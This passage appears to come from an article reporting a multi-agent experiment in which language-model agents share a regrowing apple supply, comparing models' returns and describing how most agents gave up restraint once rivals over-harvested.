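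The interface also shows how much language-model agents have changed since 2023. The models receive a map of symbols with numbered rows and columns, and they choose every move themselves. There is no path-finding code, although the prompt lists what each possible move would land on. The prompt also gives the basic rule of regrowth in detail, including that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial and that regrowth slows steeply as apples disappear. The agents of Mosquera and colleagues also had the information that regrowth depends on nearby apples and that a bare patch dies, but no information on how steeply regrowth slows.

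Every model did better than a scripted greedy policy that eats apples as soon as it can, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did clearly better. No team's apples lasted a full trial. The table gives averages for teams whose agents all used the same model. The last column is an estimate of how many apples each agent ate, calculated by dividing the return by the points per apple.

| Model | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent | Apples per agent |
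|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37% | 0.61 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

All the models except Claude Opus 5.5 ate about the same number of apples. GPT-6 Sol outscored the rest of this group because the apples it ate were worth more on average. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Sol by about 32%, with roughly half of the lead coming from eating more apples and half from eating higher-value ones. The returns therefore depend on patience with individual apples as much as on care for the shared supply.

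The weaker models hardly used what they had learned about the apples. In one published example, the three stages of a colour were worth 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points. If the other colours are worth the same, an agent that ignored ripeness would average about 0.58 points per apple, and the weakest models averaged 0.61. Yet by the end of the last trial they had discovered about 70% of the point values, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 76%. They ate about half of their apples before the best stage. An agent that waits for an apple to ripen may lose it to one of the four rivals nearby.

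Guo, Fang and colleagues didn't test a trained learner. They say that training agents to adapt to the hidden rules is an open challenge. A standard PPO agent trained on a single set of rules would learn that set and have no reason to explore when the rules changed, so a fair baseline would need training across many sets and a memory that lasts from one trial to the next. The language models do better than the greedy script, which acts by simple reflex, but that script is a much weaker baseline than the reward-sharing learners in SocialJax.

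### When restraint stops paying

Apples lasted much longer with Claude Opus 5.5 than with any other model. After the first trial of one episode, an agent noted that two players had eaten all the apples in a patch early on and that it should never take the last three apples. The teams' apples lasted longest in the second trial.

After that, the apples ran out sooner again. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because others would take the apples anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model, and many of them reached the same conclusion. The agents understood the problem, and they learned from experience that they couldn't trust the others to hold back.

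Another experiment suggests that this conclusion was correct for each agent individually. Guo, Fang and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6 Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. The selfish copies earned more than the cooperative ones no matter how many of the other players were cooperative. In SocialJax's Open version, by contrast, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did too, so a group that has learned restraint there has less reason to abandon it.

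Guo, Fang and colleagues also let five different models play together. Claude Opus 5.5's return fell to the level of the others, and the apples ran out about as fast as in the teams without it. In one note, the model wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." It no longer left apples to regrow, though it still waited for the stage that gave the highest reward.

Mosquera and colleagues recommended attacking players who strip the trees. OpenHarvest has a beam that sends a player back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 used the beam on the player it considered the worst offender and wrote that one or two hits "did not stop it". Twelve steps are only 3% of a full trial, so one agent would have to fire repeatedly to protect a patch and would lose harvesting time doing so.
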